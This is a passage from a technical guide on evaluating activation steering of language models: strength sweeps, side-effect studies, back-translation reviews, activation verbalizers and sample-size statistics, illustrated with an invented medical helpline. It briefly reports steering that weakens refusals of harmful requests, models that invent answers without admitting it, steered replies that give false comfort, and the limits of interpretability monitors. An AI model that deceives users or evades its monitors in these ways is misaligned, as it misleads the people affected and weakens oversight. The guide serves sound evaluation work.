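5. Choose the lowest strength that reaches the target and stays within every tolerance, and check that slightly higher and lower strengths give similar results.
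6. Repeat the test at that strength on new prompts, with replies as long as those in real use.

Several signs suggest that the strength is already too high:

- The vocabulary shrinks, or the same phrases keep coming back.
- Replies to unrelated questions start to resemble each other.
- The layout of a reply survives, but its content turns vague or meaningless.
- The model talks about the requested quality instead of showing it.
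- A new voice or persona appears.
- The behavior score falls as the strength rises.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Strength (share of norm) | Reassurance score | Vocabulary diversity | Replies that keep their warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.93 | 97% |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.71 | 88% |
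| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.38 | 41% |

A strength of 0.2 reaches the target and meets the helpline's 99 percent requirement for warning signs, while 0.3 does not. The reassurance scores at 0.2 and 0.5 are almost the same, so a translator that looked only at those scores could choose 0.5, where most replies no longer tell callers which symptoms to watch for.

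## Measuring unintended changes in behavior

A sweep of steering strengths only detects damage that its tests cover. The helpline's sweep counted warning signs because the manager had listed them in advance, but steering can also change things nobody thought to list, such as the model's political answers or the quality of its Korean. Researchers look for these changes by giving steered models broad sets of tests that have little to do with the request.

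### Features that shifted the wrong bias

Anthropic published the first systematic study of this kind in October 2024. Its researchers took 29 features from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, and steered the model with each at factors from −20 to 20. They ran the same tests on every steered version. To measure knowledge, they used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, which checks how often the model chooses stereotyped answers. They also had the model choose between positions on abortion and immigration.

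For all 29 features, knowledge scores held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes sample outputs that illustrate the decline. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" at 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added a comment on nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

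Unexpected effects also appeared well inside the usable range. Raising the "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent, although a feature with that label sounds like it would reduce bias. It also increased the age bias score by 13 percent, even though the label is only about gender.

Steering also had unintended effects on answers to political questions. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. Turning up a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent. The researchers interpret an even split as neutrality, but someone who asked for a neutral model might have wanted it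 to decline to pick a side.

Some features helped reduce bias. Setting the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, without making the model less accurate on BBQ.

Anthropic tested 29 features out of millions. It estimated each score from ten samples per question, so small differences may be noise. The researchers also steered the model while it processed the question, which could have changed how the model interpreted it.

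### Fourteen requests and 171 exam questions

Anthropic's researchers chose their features by hand. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, which chooses features from a sentence alone. Ten of the 14 requests they wrote concerned ordinary styles, such as being funny or concise, and the other four were more relevant to safety, such as being persuasive or misleading.

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, under four conditions: no request, the request in the prompt, Auto Steer, and both together. Each model gave 9,576 answers. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an option, which gave GPT-4o-mini text to score for behavior and coherence from 1 to 5.

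| Model and condition | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer cut accuracy from 64 to 46 percent on the smaller model and from 86 to 73 percent on the larger one. The drops in the paper's abstract are slightly bigger because they are measured from the prompting condition, where accuracy was 66 and 87 percent. Prompting did not reduce accuracy or coherence.

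Prompting also changed the behavior less. On the 70B model it raised the behavior score by 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. A prompt with almost no effect can hardly do much harm, so this result doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if a prompt worked as strongly as Auto Steer did. The comparison is more informative on the 8B model, where prompting raised the score by 0.20 points with no loss of accuracy, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.56 points and lowered accuracy by 18 points. Most behavior scores were close to either 1 or 5, so an average of about 3 usually means that some answers fully showed the behavior and others didn't show it at all.

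#### Which requests cost the most

In the "educational and accessible" case from the opening, the 8B model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.1 to 24.7 percent. This is about what random guessing would score on four-option questions, but the model was probably producing broken answers rather than guessing. Its coherence score averaged 1.7, which means that most answers were barely readable. Some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that never reached a choice, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked a valid tag marking the final choice.

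Requests for styles far from that of a usual exam answer generally reduced accuracy the most. Without steering, answers scored about 4 to 5 for being analytical, technical, diplomatic and professional, but only about 1 for being humorous, emotional or motivational. Auto Steer typically raised the low scores to between 4 and 5, but accuracy on the smaller model fell to 32.2 percent for humor and 33.3 percent for emotion. Accuracy was 60.8 percent for both concision and diplomacy. With 171 questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so the losses for humor and emotion are too large to be explained by chance, but those for concision and diplomacy could be due to chance.

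The pattern might be explained by how much each feature's activation changes. If Auto Steer clamps features, it would change a feature for formal prose less than one for jokes in an exam answer, because the formal prose feature is already active there.

"Educational" doesn't fit this explanation well, since the exam prompt already asked for something close to clear step-by-step reasoning. The request did less damage on the 70B model, where accuracy was 62.0 percent. The worst result on that model was 36.3 percent, for "motivational". The difference between the models suggests that particular edit sets were at fault, but the paper doesn't list the features or values Auto Steer chose.

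#### What could have caused the loss

Each request ran only at the default strength, so the table can't show whether the features, the strength or steering itself caused the loss. Strength is a plausible cause, given Anthropic's usable range. At a lower strength, Auto Steer might have kept the accuracy, but it might also have lost some of the requested behavior.

Sprejer and colleagues argue that steering disrupted the models' reasoning as well as their wording, because coherent answers were more often correct. Answers with the lowest coherence scores were right 30 to 35 percent of the time, and those with the highest were right 70 to 90 percent of the time. The correlation across single answers is only about 0.30, so coherence accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation in correctness. Some of that link comes from the scoring, since incoherent answers tended to lack the tag and so counted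 as wrong.

### What a prompt changes besides the request

Measuring accuracy and coherence on exam questions would miss a change in manner, so it can't show that prompting has no side effects. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*. They prompted Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5-mini to show one of twelve qualities, such as friendliness, curiosity or expertise. A judge model then compared each reply on all twelve qualities with a reply written without the request. For each quality, a win rate of 50 percent means no change.

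Replies to the request "be concise" won 25.6 percent of comparisons on expertise and 23.2 percent on helpfulness. The judge was Qwen3 8B, a small model whose expertise ratings may partly reflect length. Even so, a helpline that asked for shorter replies would want to know whether callers also find them less expert and less helpful.

Asking for both qualities only partly fixes the problem. On Llama 3, changing the request from "concise" to "concise and expert" raised the win rate for expertise from 28 to 71 percent but lowered the win rate for concision from 81 to 48 percent, so the replies were no more concise than ordinary ones. Prompting for concision while steering toward expertise did worse on both, at 66 percent for expertise and 37 percent for concision.

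Prompts can also affect a subject they never mention. In Anthropic's study, Durmus and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to hold various views on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It gave anti-immigration answers 16.3 percent of the time when told to generally support abortion rights and 51.5 percent when told to generally oppose abortion. This difference is larger than the change caused by the anti-abortion feature. The prompting baseline therefore needs the same tests as the steered model.

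### Effect and side effects across 23 methods

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made the broadest comparison so far, in October 2026. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods include two ways of prompting and two ways of retraining the model. One of the suite's 15 metrics measures how clearly the requested concept appears in the text, from 0 to 2. Three measure transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The other eleven measure side effects:

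- fluency, and relevance to what the user asked
- exam knowledge, simple mathematics, language understanding, and obedience to formatting instructions
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones

For each side-effect metric $j$, Yang and colleagues calculate the loss $d_j$ as a share of the metric's range, and then take the plain average:

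$$d_j = \frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{\text{range}_j}, \qquad \text{composite} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j$$

The sign is reversed for metrics such as bias, where a lower score is better. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by 10 percent of their range on average. The average can hide a serious fault. If a method lost 55 percent of the range on one safety test and nothing elsewhere, its composite would be only 0.05.

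Most of the adjustable methods were run at 14 strengths. Plotting the composite against the concept score gives a curve for each method, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single setting. Side effects generally grew as the concept became clearer.

In both models, whenever a steering method, at any strength, expressed the concept more clearly than a prompt, it also had worse side effects. A language model had written the prompt for each concept. The all-layer version of PSR, the method that varies its push from token to token, expressed concepts more clearly than the prompt did. It raised the concept score on the 9B model by 1.30 points, with a composite of 0.12. Someone who needs a very strong effect might still accept the worse side effects.

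Yang and colleagues also checked whether the conclusion depends on weighting the eleven metrics equally. They drew a million random sets of weights, and in at least 99.8 percent of the draws, no other method beat the prompt on both counts. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 88.6 percent on the smaller model and 92.1 percent on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage is therefore more likely to find a method that beats a prompt.

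The same goes for a person with one narrow goal. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned a separate steering vector for each of eight kinds of social bias, such as age, gender and race. The tuned vectors improved the BBQ score by 12.8 percent on average and reduced bias more than prompting did. Like the tuning by Farhang and colleagues, this method requires test questions with known answers.

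#### The wording of the prompt

The second prompt in SteerScope is a fixed one-sentence instruction to include content related to the concept even if it makes no sense. These results for Gemma 2 9B show a large difference between the two prompts. Gains and losses are in points on scales from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
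|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 1.32 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

In English, answers expressed the concept about equally strongly with the fixed prompt and with PSR, but those produced with the fixed prompt were much less relevant to the question. A badly worded prompt can therefore harm answers more than a good steering method does, and anyone who compares steering with a single careless prompt will overrate steering.

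#### Other languages

With most methods, the concept appeared almost as strongly in the other four languages as in English, but the answers got worse in other ways. HyperSteer's loss of relevance nearly doubled. Of the 15 methods with a clear enough effect on the 9B model to compare, 14 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 10 lost more fluency. On the 2B model, 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance and 9 lost more fluency.

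Yang and colleagues summarize transfer by dividing the gain in the combined *AxBench* score in the other languages by the gain in English. The prompt written for the concept kept 100 percent of its gain on the smaller model and 95 percent on the larger. HyperSteer kept 57 and 76 percent, and FLAS kept 43 and 70 percent. All-layer PSR kept 92 and 96 percent, about as much as the prompt.

Suppose a helpline steers a model to reassure callers who write in several languages. A test that checked only for reassurance would pass the Spanish replies even if they had drifted from the caller's question. Each language also needs its own unsteered baseline, because the model may already have been less fluent in Korean before steering.

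#### When weak steering raises a score

At low strengths, some interventions improved scores on tests unrelated to the concept. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, a small push raised MMLU accuracy with some methods. When Yang and colleagues reversed the push, the gain disappeared or became a loss. If any slight disturbance helped, both directions should have raised accuracy, so the improvement must come from some connection between the concept and the skill being tested.

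This improvement seems to conflict with the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which predicts that any steering increases average error over all text. Both results can be right, because MMLU tests only one skill. An unexplained improvement deserves the same attention as a loss, because it shows that the direction affects something besides what was requested. The same effect that helps with exam questions might do harm elsewhere.

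#### Steering as a dial

Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering because its strength can be adjusted more finely than words like "slightly" or "very" allow in a written instruction. Steering can also produce effects that a prompt may not. On the 2B model, all-layer PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points in English, compared with 0.96 for the written prompt and 0.77 for the fixed prompt. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt did about as well as PSR, so steering's advantage may shrink as models get better at following instructions.

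The comparison has limits. The concepts are again SAE labels, and it is easier to prompt a model to include a stated topic than to adopt a manner such as reassurance. The researchers also took MMLU answers from the probabilities the model gave each option, without letting it write any reasoning. Damage that builds up as the model writes, which probably contributed to the losses under Auto Steer, would not affect that score. The rankings of methods also differed by metric. On the 9B model, refusal of harmless requests was weakly or negatively related to most other kinds of damage, so a method that looks safe on the other measures may still refuse too much.

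### Linked safety behaviors

Two of SteerScope's tests concern refusals, which are only a small part of safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, grouped 18 datasets into nine areas of behavior, including social bias, made-up facts, moral judgment, political views and habits such as flattering the user. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to change one area at a time, and measured the effects on the others.

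They summarize the side effects as

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring stops gains and losses from canceling and gives more weight to large changes. If nine scores stay the same and a tenth moves by 30 points, the plain average is 3 points and this measure is 9.5.

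Social habits and moral or political judgment changed most, by over 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points, whereas they fell much further under Auto Steer. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions. When they removed this filter, side effects often more than doubled. These results suggest that large losses of skill are avoidable, but also that a model can pass every reasoning test after its social behavior has changed.

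The side effects also differed between models. Steering to reduce made-up facts moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The largest shifts were 28 points to the left and 25 to the right. Someone who asked for fewer invented facts probably wouldn't think to test political views, and testing them only in Gemma would lead to the wrong conclusion about Llama. In Qwen, reducing one kind of social bias could increase another.

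Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target cases reduced side effects for most goals and left the intended effect about the same. It worked poorly for social bias because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary instructions, so the edit switched on when it shouldn't have. The helpline could have the same problem if worried callers and callers asking about opening hours use similar wording.

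Steering toward a harmless goal can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* traces this to a part of the steering vector that contributes little to the goal, and reports that removing that part largely restores the refusals. Refusals therefore need testing even when the requested change has nothing to do with them.

### Side effects on unrelated prompts

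A side effect appears only in response to prompts that can elicit it, so exam questions will not show whether a model has become impatient with angry customers. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (August 2026) therefore ran every steered model on six kinds of prompt: vague requests such as "Book me a flight.", broken code, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and borderline requests. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviors.

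Interventions steered 47 to 52 of those behaviors, depending on the model, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. On average, each intervention also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviors. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole usable range of strengths, compared with less than 0.01 for random directions. Most of these changes were modest, but the largest tenth in the two bigger models exceeded 0.75 points.

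A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in unintended changes. For instance, steering a model toward initiative also tends to make its explanations longer. Differences in length explained at most 19 percent of the links between behaviors, so the trade-off involves more than word count.

Steering can have opposite side effects on two behaviors, depending on which one is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were statistically significant, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. Cosine similarity between two steering directions can't predict these opposite effects, because it is the same whichever direction comes first. This rules out the common shortcut of assuming that dissimilar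 directions won't interfere. In these tests, low similarity to the refusal direction was also no evidence that steering left refusals unchanged.

#### Choosing what to test first

Running the full set of tests took about 128,000 replies per model. Ong and colleagues found a cheaper way to guess which way a behavior will move, using fewer than 2,100 replies from the unsteered model:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

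Here $v_i$ is the steering direction, and $W$ is a matrix that predicts a later layer's activation from the activation at the steered layer. The vector $r_j$ is a probe that estimates how strongly a reply shows behavior $j$ from that later activation. If the product is positive, steering should increase the behavior. This product is close to the first-order formula for interference between features, with a whole behavior in place of a later feature.

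For the strongest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depends mainly on how easily a behavior shifts under any steering. A tester could use the forecast to decide which behaviors to check first, but not as a substitute for checking. The scores also depend on the judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with it, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviors they checked.

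### A measurement list

For each request, the tester should give the same prompts to the unsteered model, the model with a carefully written instruction, the steered model, and the model steered along a random direction of equal length. Each row below needs its own result.

| Measure | Tests to run | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| The requested behavior | Replies within the scope of the request, scored on the written criteria | Compare steering and prompting at settings that produce the same gain |
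| Fluency | Human or model grades for readability and relevance, on replies of realistic length | Look at the spread of scores as well as the average |
| Skills | Knowledge, reasoning and formatting tasks, including some that require written reasoning | Count missing answers separately from wrong ones |
| Safety behavior | Refusal of harmful requests and of harmless ones, social bias, flattery, moral and political judgment | Investigate changes in either direction, and repeat the tests for each model |
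| Unrelated prompts | Vague requests, code, documents, upset users and creative writing | Include behaviors that the steering direction doesn't seem to resemble |
| Other languages | The same messages in every language that users write | Compare with the unsteered model in that language, and grade relevance as well as the requested behavior |

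## Deciding whether the intervention is fit for release

The measurement list can produce dozens of results for one request, and someone has to decide whether they justify a release. The checks below start with those that take minutes, because finding a fatal fault early saves work. The helpline's edit set has to pass each check before anyone runs the next. The helpline's numbers are again invented.

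| Check | Effort | Pass condition for "more reassuring" |
|---|---|---|
| Blind description of the edit set | Ten minutes for one person | The description matches the request and mentions nothing that must stay the same |
| Blind description of replies | An hour for each of five people | At least four of the five pick the intended request, and nobody reports a loss of urgency |
| Descriptions of activations | A few hours of computing | No unrequested theme appears more often than without steering |
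| Full test of the specification | Thousands of replies | Every tolerance holds after allowing for chance |
| Altered conditions | The same messages in several changed forms | Every tolerance holds in the worst form |
| Written instruction | All of the output tests again | Steering provides something the helpline needs and the instruction doesn't |

### Describing the change without knowing the request

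Reviewers can check a steering intervention by back-translation. Someone who hasn't seen the request describes the intervention, and a reviewer compares the description with the request. A publisher who can't read Japanese can check a translation into Japanese the same way, by asking a second translator who hasn't seen the original to put the Japanese back into English.

The edit set comes first because it is short. Suppose it strengthens the features labeled "warm acknowledgment" and "step-by-step advice" and weakens the one labeled "hedged medical statements". The reader, who sees only these labels, writes that the model will be "kinder and more practical, with fewer maybes". The manager didn't ask for fewer maybes, and the helpline's specification requires the model to keep admitting uncertainty, so the reviewer deletes the third feature from the set. This check depends on accurate labels,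 since a false label would make the reader's description false too.

The replies themselves are better evidence. Five readers each get 20 pairs of replies, one steered and one unsteered, to the same messages. The steered replies are all marked A or all marked B, and the readers don't know which is which. They first describe the difference in their own words, because a list of options would suggest answers. Then they learn which set is steered and choose the likeliest request from four:

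- acknowledge the worry and give a clear next step
- make symptoms sound less serious
- keep replies short and simple
- sound more formal

Readers who guessed would get at least four of five right only 1.6 percent of the time. The test includes the second option because the helpline fears that misreading most, and obviously wrong alternatives alone would make the test too easy.

If three readers choose the first option and two choose the second, pointing to a reply that calls a swollen, painful calf "nothing to lose sleep over", the edit set fails. Even one such comment would deserve a follow-up, since the readers see few replies. If 9 percent of steered replies contained false comfort, a set of 20 would include at least one about 85 percent of the time, but at a rate of 1 percent, it would do so only about 18 percent of the time. The messages should therefore include several from callers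 with serious symptoms, where false comfort would do the most harm.

A language model can stand in for some of the readers, unless it wrote the contrast examples or the scoring criteria, because it would then repeat any misreading of the request in them.

### Reading the activations as well as the replies

The verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder describes activations in English, so a reviewer can use it as a second check by comparing its descriptions of the steered and unsteered activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested how well such descriptions reveal a steered concept. They added steering vectors for 58 concepts to layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model processed 48 ordinary documents. A judge model then decided whether each description was noticeably about the added concept.

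The standard verbalizer was trained on activations from layer 24, but it revealed the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that received 28 layers at once was also more sensitive, which Bazzani and Mossing call unsurprising because it had access to the layer they steered. Someone checking an edit should therefore look at the steered layer or soon after it, as well as at the layer the verbalizer was built for.

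The test was also easier than the helpline's problem. Its main scores come from an added vector as long as the layer's median activation, whereas a careful strength sweep might select one a fifth as long. A judge could also recognize the test's concepts by topic. A description that doesn't mention false comfort is therefore weak evidence that the edit hasn't caused any.

#### False statements in the descriptions

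Descriptions of activations also contain many false statements. For the version built for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people or things and 24 percent about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. They trust a claim more when it recurs at several tokens, and they confirm important readings by other methods. For instance, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found English prompts paired with untranslated replies in other languages.

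Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short training phase in which a judge model rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but sensitivity to steered concepts fell. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Errors are harder to find in a vague description, but it is also less likely to mention what a reviewer needs to know.

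They also tested whether descriptions reveal that a model has made something up. They had Qwen look up facts with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented an answer without admitting it. Honest transcripts triggered a false alarm about 1 percent of the time. Even at that rate, if the helpline screened 10,000 replies, 50 of which had a real fault, and the screen caught half of those, it would raise 25 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The fabrication scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare versions.

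The descriptions may still be worth using. Qwen judged a writer's age group, native language or historical period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, under almost every wording of the question. Activations can thus contain information that is missing from the model's answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so having a strong model read the conversations may reveal more than using a verbalizer on a small model.

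Anthropic bases production monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. But in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) judged these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense (*Interpretability team priorities update*). Reviewers deciding on a release can therefore treat the tools' descriptions as a reason for suspicion, but shouldn't use them to clear an edit set that has failed another check.

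At the helpline, a reviewer could collect descriptions at ten tokens in each of 40 replies, with and without steering. The unsteered replies are essential because a caller who writes "please tell me it's nothing" may put that idea into the activations even without the edit. If a theme such as "symptom is harmless" recurs in 11 steered replies and 3 unsteered ones, the reviewer has reason to look more closely at how the edit set affects warnings.

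### Finding the stage that failed

Two readers have reported false comfort, and the descriptions also suggest it, but neither result shows what to fix. The translator might have misread the request, chosen bad features, or set the strengths too high. Evaluators can look for the cause by replacing one automatic stage with an expert's work and leaving the others unchanged.

In a test of "expert features with automatic strengths", an expert should pick the features and the translator's own procedure should then set their strengths. In the reverse test, the translator picks the features and an expert sets their strengths with a sweep. Copying strengths from one edit set to another doesn't isolate a stage, because the right strength differs between features.

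Suppose the helpline tests each version on the same 400 messages from worried callers:

| Examples | Features | Strengths | Reassurance score | Replies with false comfort | Broken replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | 3.8 | 36 | 24 |
| Not needed | Expert | Automatic | 3.7 | 4 | 22 |
| Automatic | Automatic | Expert | 3.7 | 32 | 2 |
| Not needed | Expert | Expert | 3.6 | 2 | 2 |
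| Expert | Automatic | Automatic | 3.8 | 6 | 24 |

The reassurance scores are close, so the improvements don't come from making the replies less reassuring. With expert features, false comfort falls from 36 replies to 4, while the number of broken replies hardly changes. With expert strengths, broken replies fall from 24 to 2, but false comfort falls only from 36 to 32, which could be chance. The edit set therefore has two separate faults, and lowering its strengths would have fixed only the broken replies.

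The mistake came from the translator's contrast examples, not from its choice of features. It turned "more reassuring" into examples that denied danger. In the last row, the expert wrote only the contrast examples, including calm replies that still sent callers to a doctor, and the translator did everything else. False comfort fell to 6 replies, which shows that the feature search works well enough when it has good examples.

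The simplest repair is to supply the examples by hand, keep the automatic feature search, and set the strengths with a sweep. The table doesn't include that combination, so the helpline has to test it before relying on it. Faults can also interact. If each expert replacement had failed alone but the two together had passed, the helpline would need both. If even the fully expert version kept giving false comfort, the next thing to check would be the SAE or steering itself.

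The test takes five runs, so it is best run after a failure. If there are many candidate features, Duan's screen for side effects could help the expert decide which to try first.

### How many prompts are enough

The repaired edit set now faces the full specification, and a pass there depends on how many prompts the helpline tests. Take the strictest requirement, that steering never removes advice to call an ambulance. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

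$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the intervention causes no failures in 300 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. The bound rises to about 1.6 percent with one failure and about 2.1 percent with two.

Even the 0.5 percent bound from the specification's 600 emergency messages can be too loose for a rare but terrible mistake. If the helpline handles 2,000 emergencies a year, the edit could pass the test perfectly and still cause ten callers a year to lose the advice. Lowering that limit to one caller a year would require a perfect score on 6,000 messages. It makes more sense to disable the edit in emergencies and use the test to check that safeguard.

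The prompts also have to be different from each other. Thirty messages with ten replies each make 300 results, but a message that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again. If $m$ replies share each message and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of results is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If each message gets ten replies and replies to the same message have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 results provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to more than 5 percent.

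#### Measuring a small drop

For accuracy, the problem is telling a small loss from noise. The 95 percent margin of error for a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Sprejer and colleagues used 171 exam questions, so a score near 86 percent is uncertain by about 5 points either way. That was enough questions to detect Auto Steer's 12-point loss on the larger model, but too few to detect a 2-point loss.

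To detect a drop from 85.5 to 83.5 percent using separate questions for the steered and unsteered models, each model needs about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 5{,}100$$

questions. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real drop of that size.

Asking both models the same questions is usually far cheaper, because questions that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If $d$ is the drop and $c$ is the share of questions where exactly one model is right, then

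$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{c-d^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose steering turns 4 percent of answers from right to wrong and 2 percent from wrong to right. Then $c$ is 0.06, $d$ is 0.02, and about 1,200 questions are enough. If steering changes the correctness of a fifth of the answers and $d$ stays the same, the number rises to about 3,900. The number of questions saved depends on how often steering changes correctness, which a small pilot can measure.

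Failing to detect a drop in accuracy doesn't show that there is none. The helpline allows accuracy on doses and other medical facts to fall by at most 1 point, so the whole plausible range for the drop has to lie within that limit. If steering has no real effect on accuracy but flips 4 percent of the answers, the test needs about 2,500 paired questions to give the intervention an 80 percent chance of passing, using a one-sided 95 percent bound. Warning signs also need a large enough sample. If they are kept in 199 of 200 replies, the observed rate is 99.5 percent, above the required 99, but the true loss could be as high as 2.4 percent. With one failure, the test would need about 475 replies to bring the bound under 1 percent.

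#### Running many tests

A broad set of tests will sometimes find harm where there is none. If an edit has no side effects, fifteen independent tests at the 5 percent level will give at least one false alarm with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

SteerScope has 15 metrics, but they overlap, so its exact figure would differ. The usual remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold among the tests, which means ignoring any result that chance alone would produce more than 1 time in 300. This is the wrong choice for a medical service because it also makes real harm easier to miss.

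It works better to repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new prompts. The chance that at least one harmless difference raises an alarm both times is about 4 percent. The repeat should use more prompts than the original, because two tests that would each catch a real loss 80 percent of the time would both catch it only 64 percent of the time.

The opposite mistake is to keep adjusting the edit set until it passes. If a bad edit set has a 10 percent chance of passing, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten bad ones will pass. The helpline should therefore set aside a group of messages for a single final test. If the edit set fails and somebody repairs it, the helpline should test the repaired version on new messages.

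### Keeping the setting fixed while conditions change

All of these calculations assume that the test messages resemble real ones. Callers misspell words, paste in long histories and write in other languages, and nobody will recalibrate the edit for each caller. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. It chooses one strength per method on separate calibration data, freezes it, and then applies three tests, called gates.

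| Gate | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Control | The average probability of the target answer reaches at least 0.70 and rises by at least 0.15, accuracy rises by at least 5 points, and results are stable across questions |
| Skills | Average accuracy on four general tests falls by no more than 2 points |
| Robustness | In the worst altered condition, the target answer keeps at least 80 percent of its probability |

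The altered conditions include a role for the model to play, an instruction to take a particular stance, options numbered 1 and 2 instead of A and B, a translation into Chinese, and the question encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The last condition rebuilds the steering vector from a tenth of the examples.

Only two methods were tested under every condition, and only for one behavior, refusing requests. One steers along the difference between the average activations of two groups. The other, ITI, trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations and steers perpendicular to the boundary.

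| Model | Method | Probability of target answer, before and after steering | Change in general accuracy (points) | Share of probability kept in worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Difference of averages | 0.65 to 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ITI | 0.65 to 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Difference of averages | 0.67 to 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | ITI | 0.67 to 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% |
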